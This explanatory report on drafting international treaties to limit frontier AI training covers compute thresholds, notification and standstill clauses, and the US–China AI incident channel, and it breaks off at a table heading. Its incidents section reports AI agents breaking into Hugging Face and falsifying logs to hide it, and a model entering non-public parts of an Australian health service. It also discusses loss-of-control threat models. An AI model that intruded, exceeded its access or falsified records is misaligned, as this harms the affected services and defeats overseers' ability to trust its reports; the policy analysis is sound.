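# Designing International Agreements on Frontier AI Training: Notification, Standstills, Exceptions and Entry into Force

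## What such an agreement would regulate, and the choices its drafters face

An international agreement on frontier AI training would be a set of commitments between states about building the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Frontier" refers to whichever models lead at a given time, so a model can be frontier one year and not the next. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed many drafts and outlines, ranging from only a duty to tell other governments about a planned model to a ban on training anything above a stated size.

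No international limit on frontier training was in force in early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as work in progress (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but made no major breakthrough. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

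US official texts now often use "super intelligence", or "SI", where others write AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to make this substitution (the text of the order is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The new term has the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers, however, already use almost the same word for something much narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which by the paper's account nobody has yet built. A clause on "SI" could therefore cover ordinary software already on sale or nothing that yet exists, depending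 on which definition a court or negotiator uses. The US and Chinese governments already use different terms in their accounts of the September summit. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes an American text about an "SI Dialogue" and a Chinese one about dialogue on AI.

### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is the computation that finds these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual one and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, developers adapt the resulting model, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. Running the finished model to answer users is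 called inference and does not change the weights.

A frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to house and cool them, a great deal of electricity, and staff who can keep the computation going and improve the algorithms. A hypothetical run might use 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 40,000 would cost about $1.25 billion, excluding construction. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw up to 28 megawatts, excluding cooling. Because chips differ in speed, proposals often count them in H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one H100.

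The usual measure of a run's size is its total of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes they achieve 40% of that rate. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hypothetical run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

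The other estimate starts from the model:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is there because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to produce the guess and about four to work out the correction. (In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those count.) A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data again gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. Having two formulas is useful because they rest on different evidence. An inspector can estimate the hardware figure from chip counts and power use without seeing the model, then compare it with the figure implied by the developer's records.

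*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them regulate models above some amount of training computation. People worry about what models can do, and capability tends to increase with computation, a regularity known as scaling laws. A compute threshold can therefore serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Computation also depends on physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to detect and withhold than an idea. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. But scaling laws are observations rather than laws of nature, and better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given capability requires. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computation used in post-training and inference.

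### The harms in view, and the benefits at stake

Proponents of limits worry most about loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue ends of their own and that humans can no longer correct or stop. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that because an automated process sets a model's weights, developers cannot read its goals from the weights or write the goals they want into them. They also argue that a system capable enough to disempower humanity would leave no second attempt. They acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that developers will fail to solve this problem in time, and experts disagree about how likely the outcome is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

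Misuse is a more familiar danger. Criminals or terrorists could use capable models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. States could also go to war. Scher and colleagues fear that AI capabilities could weaken nuclear deterrence and so reward whoever strikes first. War on the Rocks describes a more immediate case from spring 2026, when Washington and Beijing came close to war over an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false.

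Scholefield and colleagues collect three arguments from the literature for an international agreement, rather than leaving each country to regulate its own companies. The chip supply chain is global, so checking compliance probably requires cooperation; the harms cross borders; and a government that fears falling behind will be tempted to neglect safety.

Opponents point to the drawbacks of a limit. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called AI the greatest transformation since the industrial revolution and rejected any global regulation that might hold it back, though he granted that it has some bad elements that need careful handling. Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposal would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry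 and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think racing ahead is worse.

### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is an agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law, whatever its title. A "convention", a "protocol" and an "agreement" can all be treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the rules on how treaties begin and end. China is a party to it. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but American governments have treated much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

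That history illustrates the difference between the first two steps, signature and ratification. By signing, a state endorses the text and signals that it means to join. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed doesn't yet have to carry out its terms, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A careful drafter would specify in the text whether a signatory that hurried through an enormous training run would breach that duty. The state consents to the obligations themselves when it later ratifies the treaty, usually after a domestic procedure. A US president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties.

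A treaty begins to bind states only when it enters into force. Drafters can make this depend on a date, a number of ratifications, ratification by certain named states, or some combination. If they don't specify a trigger, the treaty enters into force by default once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait, which matters for AI because several generations of models may appear during one ratification debate.

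A state may join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of a particular provision for that state. The treaty can forbid reservations, and the Vienna Convention rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state can lawfully leave by withdrawing, normally after a period of notice. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may withdraw only if it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must then give twelve months' notice.

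A political declaration can have the same signatories as a treaty and even similar wording, but the signatories do not intend to create legal duties. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European states, the United States and Canada promised, among other things, to announce large military manoeuvres. A state that breaks such a promise faces diplomatic consequences but no legal ones. War on the Rocks classes the US–China understandings on AI as voluntary commitments of this kind and notes that they have no means of verification or enforcement.

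Companies' pledges are even weaker as a restraint between states, because a company cannot commit its government. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported one such accord among technology executives in September 2026. Trump signed it too, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It covers matters such as internal controls and an external auditor. If one of the companies abandoned it, China would have no legal claim against the United States.

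### Three kinds of clause

Suppose several states negotiate a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company in one of them plans the 40,000-chip run described above, which would use slightly more, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold and the clauses that follow are hypothetical.

A notification clause amounts to "tell us before you train":

> Each party shall inform the other parties at least 30 days before a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP begins on its territory.

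The company may go ahead. Its government breaks the treaty only if it gives notice late or not at all. The other parties get a month to ask questions or prepare, but they have no right to object.

A standstill means "do not train above this size until a date":

> Until 31 December 2028, each party shall prevent training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory.

Now the run itself is a breach, even if the government announces it openly. The company could stay lawful by cutting its plan to 30,000 chips over the same 90 days, which would reach about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original plan becomes lawful again on 1 January 2029 unless the parties have extended the clause. To meet the "shall prevent" obligation, each party would need a domestic law with licences or penalties, because a treaty binds states and companies do most frontier training.

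An exception adds "except for these facilities":

> The preceding article does not apply to the facilities that the Annex names.

If the Annex names a national laboratory's computing centre and the run takes place there, the run does not breach the agreement. An exception operates only by narrowing another duty, and one like this gives developers a reason to move their largest projects to the exempt site. Exceptions take several forms. A general exception lets every party exclude a class of conduct, such as measures for public security. The Annex in the example is a national exception list, which names what particular parties may go on doing. A carve-out leaves a whole subject, often military use, outside the agreement. Negotiators write all of these into the common text, whereas a state attaches a reservation on its own initiative.

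Actual proposals mix these elements. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above one threshold, require approval and monitoring for runs between that threshold and a lower one, and leave smaller runs alone. Scholefield and colleagues would allow development above a threshold to continue under strict oversight, but let a network of national AI safety institutes pause it if they judged the risk unacceptable. Requiring approval falls between notification and a standstill, because the run may go ahead, but only after someone else has agreed.

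### The drafter's decisions in order

The choices come in a rough sequence, because each answer narrows the ones after it.

1. What to measure. Training computation is the usual candidate. A limit on dangerous capabilities would come closer to the actual worry, but Scholefield and colleagues report that tests of capability remain an immature science and cannot certify that a system is safe.
2. What to require: notice, approval, or a halt. Behind this lies a dispute over the burden of proof. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect that regulators will have to show a model to be dangerous before they can stop it, while others want developers to show that it is safe before they proceed.
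3. What to exempt. Scher and colleagues, whose proposal is among the strictest, would still let people go on using current AI models. Military work and medical research are obvious subjects for bargaining.
4. How to check. A party can hide a broken promise to notify as easily as a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips, track new ones and at first give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Exemptions complicate the work, since an inspector who finds a large run must also establish whether it was a permitted one.
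5. How it ends. The drafters can fix a date, name a condition for loosening the limit, or leave the matter to later meetings. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. A party's right to withdraw early belongs to the same decision.
6. Who must join before anyone is bound. On the estimate of Scher and colleagues, the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up, and a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. If that is even roughly right, a short standstill could begin with two parties, while a long one would need a way to bring in the rest.

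## Choosing what to measure and limit

A treaty could limit the chips that factories make, the clusters that owners build from them, the training runs that developers do on those clusters, the methods that researchers supply, or the capabilities of the finished model. Most drafts limit the size of training runs, and some add rules on the other parts of this process to cover what that limit misses.

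### Training computation and the proposed thresholds

A limit on training computation covers the large runs that produce today's leading models. Developers plan these runs in advance and know roughly how much computation they will need, so a government can tell a company whether a planned run is lawful before it starts. The limit does not cover methods that make a model more capable without a large run. Outsiders also have to estimate the total computation because they cannot observe it directly.

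The compute thresholds in the drafts differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹. (Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author.) Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also ban training above 10²⁴, and add monitoring above 10²² and a separate ban on post-training above 10²³. MIRI's later, shorter *Summary* has the same figures.

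Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would license runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban them above 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling. The review by Scholefield and colleagues adds proposals from Robert Trager and others, from the campaign group PauseAI, and from Tolga Bilge, who would reserve runs above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty sets no figure and leaves both the threshold and the method of counting to national AI safety institutes.

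| Proposal | Oversight above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | Cluster rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | Report large concentrations, no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴; post-training 10²³ | Monitor above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Bilge | 10²³, joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ (example) | – |
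| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to the institutes | – | – |

The hypothetical run of 40,000 H100s for 90 days would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 120 times the threshold of the MIRI ban. Aguirre would allow it with a licence. *A Narrow Path* has the same limits as Aguirre on the run itself but would still forbid this one, because it caps a cluster at 10¹⁹ operations a second and 40,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10¹⁹.

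Scher and colleagues set the upper threshold at 10²⁴ because it was slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, and because it left a buffer against better algorithms. They don't claim to know the level at which training becomes dangerous. The lower threshold, 10²², is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

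Two drafts with the same compute threshold can also forbid different things. Miotti would prohibit the possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP as well as their development. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that GPT-4, which was already on sale in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Miotti's treaty, read literally, would have outlawed it. Scher and colleagues would limit only further training of existing models, which is the purpose of their post-training threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights that nobody can recall, but a government can still stop a company from using another 5 × 10²³ FLOP to improve one of them.

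A drafter must also define "operation". Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of the arithmetic in large runs at 16 bits or fewer. Miotti's clause would therefore need a conversion rule. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no allowance by switching to shorter numbers.

An agreement also has to define where a training run begins. Suppose a company has an old model write a billion worked solutions and trains a new, smaller model on them. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which appears to leave out the computation used to write the solutions. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre traces back and counts every computation that could have affected the result, including data preparation and the output of earlier models, and stops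 only where a human has significantly changed the input. This broader count is harder to evade, but an inspector would need records from projects that may have ended years before.

### Clusters and chip production

A cluster limit applies to computing speed instead of the total computation used in training. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents if the chips share a site, work together on a task or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. That threshold is roughly the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limit on chips. The newer text adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on total memory to make it harder to split one large run among many small sites.

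The two kinds of limit work together because a slow cluster needs a long time to do anything large:

seconds needed = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The earlier draft lists an H100's 16-bit speed as 990 teraFLOP (9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations) a second; the newer one lists 989. If the chips achieve 40% of the 990 figure and never stop, sixteen of them reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years, while a cluster of 100,000 reaches 10²⁴ in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP in "around one week", which fits chips running at full speed. At either speed, an owner who stays below the cluster limit would need years to break the training ban, while the owner of a very large data centre could break it before an inspector arrived.

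The same calculation shows which of a draft's limits restricts training most. Under *A Narrow Path*, the fastest lawful cluster would need almost eight years at 40% utilisation to reach the 10²⁷ ceiling, so the cluster cap is the tighter limit. Aguirre's faster clusters could reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months.

A limit on cluster size does not distinguish between training a new model and answering questions from users of an old one, because the same hardware can do both. Clusters also quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies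 may do better. Still, a 16-chip limit is far below what anyone can see from outside, so it depends on owners' declarations and on tracking chips from the factory.

Chip production is the easiest part of the AI supply chain to monitor. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. A limit on chip output could serve as a kind of pause, but it would restrict all future uses of the chips, including harmless ones, and would not affect chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them.

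### How a fixed threshold drifts

If better algorithms and data cut the computation that a given capability requires by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years

equivalent run at signature = threshold × *r*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and others. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after signature would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. At a factor of 6 a year, it would achieve what took about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the compute of the hypothetical 40,000-chip run. An unchanged treaty limit would therefore permit far more capable models than it did at signature.

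The rate of algorithmic progress is not well known. Ho and others estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That interval means the computation needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After three years, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore permit the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A yearly factor of 6 lies just outside the interval, but their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they leave out gains from newer post-training methods. Progress is also uneven. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

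To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the ban's compute threshold. After three years at a factor of 3 a year, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 68 days. At a factor of 6 a year, it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level where monitoring now begins, and the same 16 chips could perform that in under nine days. A cluster that nobody has to declare could then train the kind of model the treaty was written to prevent. Lowering the cluster limit as well would cover many more owners and ever smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement likely to fail first.

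Scher and colleagues point out that AI capability grows through both computation and algorithms, so if only one is limited, the other can still raise capability. This is the main argument for limiting research as well as computation. They would restrict work on distributed training, on faster or more efficient AI chips and how to make them, and on training methods that greatly raise general capability or cut the computation needed to reach it. Such a rule could also cover an approach to AI that needs few chips, which a FLOP limit would miss.

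Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, and harder to define. A technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general one, and nobody can withdraw a method after publication. Scher and colleagues argue that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that governments could learn something from interviews and whistleblower schemes. They also call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". The case for such restrictions depends on how long the treaty lasts. At their rate, the drift over six months is less than a factor of 2, so a ban on research would achieve little. Over ten years it is a factor of about 59,000, and no FLOP threshold would remain effective on its own.

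### Computation or capabilities

Some researchers reject computation as a measure altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Sara Hooker's argument that a fixed threshold is shortsighted because the relation between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A large training run may produce a harmless model, and a small one may produce a model that is very good at one dangerous thing.

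Developers can also use known methods to stay under the computation threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation than usual when the model answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one and keeps much of the large model's ability.

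Inference, the computation a model uses to answer, is probably the most serious gap in a measure based on training computation. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or tries it a thousand times and picks the best attempt, can do things it could not do in one pass, yet its training total stays the same. None of the existing threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in the measure. But inference continues for as long as people use a model, so its total depends on customers and is unknown when training begins. A treaty could limit how much computation one task may use, but checking compliance would require monitoring the ordinary use of AI.

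An agreement could instead limit what models can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but they do not propose it because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing the finished model is too late if the treaty is meant to prevent that model from existing. Once it exists, governments must also control who runs it.

Tests also have problems. A small change in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, as Scholefield and colleagues note, and testers cannot list every dangerous ability in advance. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes may be unable to help either, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions. Righetti suggests experiments that would persuade a sceptical government,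 such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model get further towards a weapon. Such a trial would take time, and two hostile governments would have to agree on its design.

Limits defined by capability are also hard to enforce. PauseAI's threshold includes "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4", which the group warns may be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a property no inspector could safely test. Under their Article II, the parties therefore presume that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This allows a breach of the capability ban to be proved by counting training operations.

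Researchers still disagree about computation thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps in the literature: people who support the thresholds if governments apply them well, people who would avoid them, and people who would use them only together with other measures. For a ban that must work before training starts, the objections to computation thresholds seem weaker than the objections to capability tests. Two inspectors who distrust each other can check the same chip records and reach roughly the same total, but they could not count on similar agreement from a capability test. The objections to thresholds are stronger against a treaty that treats everything below the threshold as safe. Capability tests are more useful during a training run, when they can show that a lawful model needs a closer look, and afterwards, as evidence that the threshold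 is set at the wrong level.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using them in the second way. Regulators would give new models a broad set of tests, without trying to detect particular dangers. If a model reached a known level of performance with a third of the computation its predecessor needed, regulators could justify lowering the threshold to match. Because the tests are imprecise, the proposal includes a substantial safety margin. Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's technical body similarly use results from models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to track how fast algorithms were improving despite the restrictions.

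### Who may change the number

Existing laws let officials revise thresholds. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, without putting a new law through the full Parliament. In an agreement between states, each change raises the question of who can impose a stricter limit on whom.

Miotti provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and would let an international agency, which the parties have yet to negotiate, adjust them. With algorithms improving threefold each year, a threshold set at one conference would be three times too high a year later. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20% at that rate of improvement.

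The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure for changing a threshold. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can make a change immediately, but it lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It* site had a 15-member council that would try for consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority. A majority could have imposed a lower limit on the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that. The veto makes the treaty easier to join, but it also lets one government with a promising project restore the old limit a month after an emergency cut.

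Drafters could avoid the vote by writing the decline into the text, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. No party could then veto the reductions, but the schedule could be too slow after another advance like the transformer, so the treaty would still need an emergency power. Under either method, drafters should also settle what happens to a run that was lawful when it started. A company three weeks into a 90-day run may already have passed the new limit when the notice arrives. If the treaty exempts runs in progress, other companies will hurry to start before each revision. If it doesn't, developers will have to keep their runs some margin below the published limit.

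## Notification-only agreements

A notification-only agreement leaves each state free to go ahead with training, so a badly set threshold does less harm than it would under a ban. If the threshold is too low, the result is mostly extra paperwork rather than a halt to harmless research. Drafters can also set it low enough at the outset to leave a wide margin for better algorithms, instead of renegotiating it every few months. They still have to settle what triggers the duty, who receives the notice and when, what it contains, who else may see it, and whether the recipient can act on it.

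### The terms of a notice

A planned training run is the natural trigger for notification under an agreement about training, since developers can forecast its size. A computing cluster is easier for outsiders to see, and one notice covers every run that follows, but it doesn't show what the owner will do with the chips. A test result measures the danger more directly. But if the parties had to report, for example, any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, a developer could avoid reporting by never running the test, unless the treaty also made the test compulsory.

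Incidents are the most obvious reason for governments to talk, but they can be reported only after someone notices them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. The agents were built on OpenAI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of its discovery, its notice would have come about a week after the attack ended.

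The notice can go to one other government, to all the parties, to an international body or to the public. Within the receiving state, it must also reach the people who might otherwise misread the event. Norway notified Russia and other countries weeks before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995. The message never got to the Russian radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. A warning about a runaway AI agent would similarly be of little use if it reached a finance ministry but not the people defending hospital networks.

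A treaty can require both a forecast before a training run, which gives the recipient time to react, and a correction at the end, when more accurate figures are available. A company will disclose more in either notice if it goes confidentially to a small technical office than if it goes to a register open to its competitors.

The recipient of a notice may have a right only to be told about a training run, or also to ask questions or insist on consultations before the run begins. If the recipient can make the developer wait until the recipient is satisfied, the agreement is no longer notification-only, even if its text calls the document a notice.

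### A notice for one large run

Take the hypothetical run of 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A fairly full notice might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a rival government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A | Which laboratory is about to produce a new model |
| Site | Coordinates of the data centre | Where to point a satellite, and where to attempt spying or sabotage |
| Dates | Starts 1 March, lasts 90 days | When a new model could exist, and a first guess at its release |
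| Hardware | 40,000 H100s | The scale of the investment, and a figure to compare with the site's power use |
| Total computation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Roughly how capable the model may be |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens | The model's probable size, once combined with the previous line |
| Purpose | General-purpose text and code | Little, because the developer can change its plans |
| Safety tests planned | Cyberattack and biology tests | Which dangerous abilities the developer thinks possible |
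| Contact | A duty officer, day and night | Whom to call if something goes wrong |

The rival can learn more by combining the fields. Dividing the total computation by six times the number of tokens gives one trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up a terabyte, which would just fit in the memory of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. From this, the rival can estimate what the model will cost to run.

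Competitors could also use the hardware line to work out how efficiently the developer used its chips. If 40,000 chips ran for 90 days at a full 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declared total is 39% of that. This share is a measure of engineering skill, so companies have good reason to keep it secret.

A shorter form would protect most of this. If the notice gave the computation only as "between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP", the same calculation would put the share between 32% and 100%, which is nearly useless to a rival. Leaving out the token count would hide the size of the model. However, if the form also left out the site and the chips, it would lose the details that an outsider could compare with satellite images or electricity use.

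### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed in principle to notify each other of AI incidents but have made no such promise about training runs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of it. Less than a week later, both governments announced the agreement in principle among the results of President Xi's state visit.

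*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that one uses "SI" and the other "AI". Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November. Each has only one sentence on the incident channel, which says that the countries agreed to establish it. *Urgent* (2026), a short announcement from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds no details about how the channel would operate.

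China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the existing economic and trade consultations, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent in the lead, so trade negotiators supervise the work. Its statement, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, counts a first session as already held. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

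Two months later, most of the terms a drafter would need were still missing. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent had described a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. He also said later talks could cover the dangers of uncontrollable agents and of non-state actors gaining cyber or biological weapons capabilities (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

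Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's test, since the company is based in the United States, but it might not meet Chan's. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records. That incident would meet neither test, because Australia is not one of the two countries and nobody has shown serious harm.

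Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly, so that the other side doesn't mistake it for an attack, but it is very unlikely to announce an attack it has ordered. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, argued that the two countries lack a common understanding of when to give notice and how to respond, so even with honest alerts, one could misread a technical event as hostile.

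Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the governments define a "genuine security threat" as distinct from commercial rivalry, a distinction taken from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. The September texts contain no such definition.

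The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November produced general assurances. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI was not in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so it defines no duty to notify anyone. The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The two teams had been preparing its agenda and participant list, and any working terms for the channel would have had to come from that session.

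### Reporting duties inside countries

A government can notify another only of incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Some domestic reporting rules already exist, but none of the laws below requires one state to inform another.

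| Law | Whom it covers | What they report, and when | Recipient |
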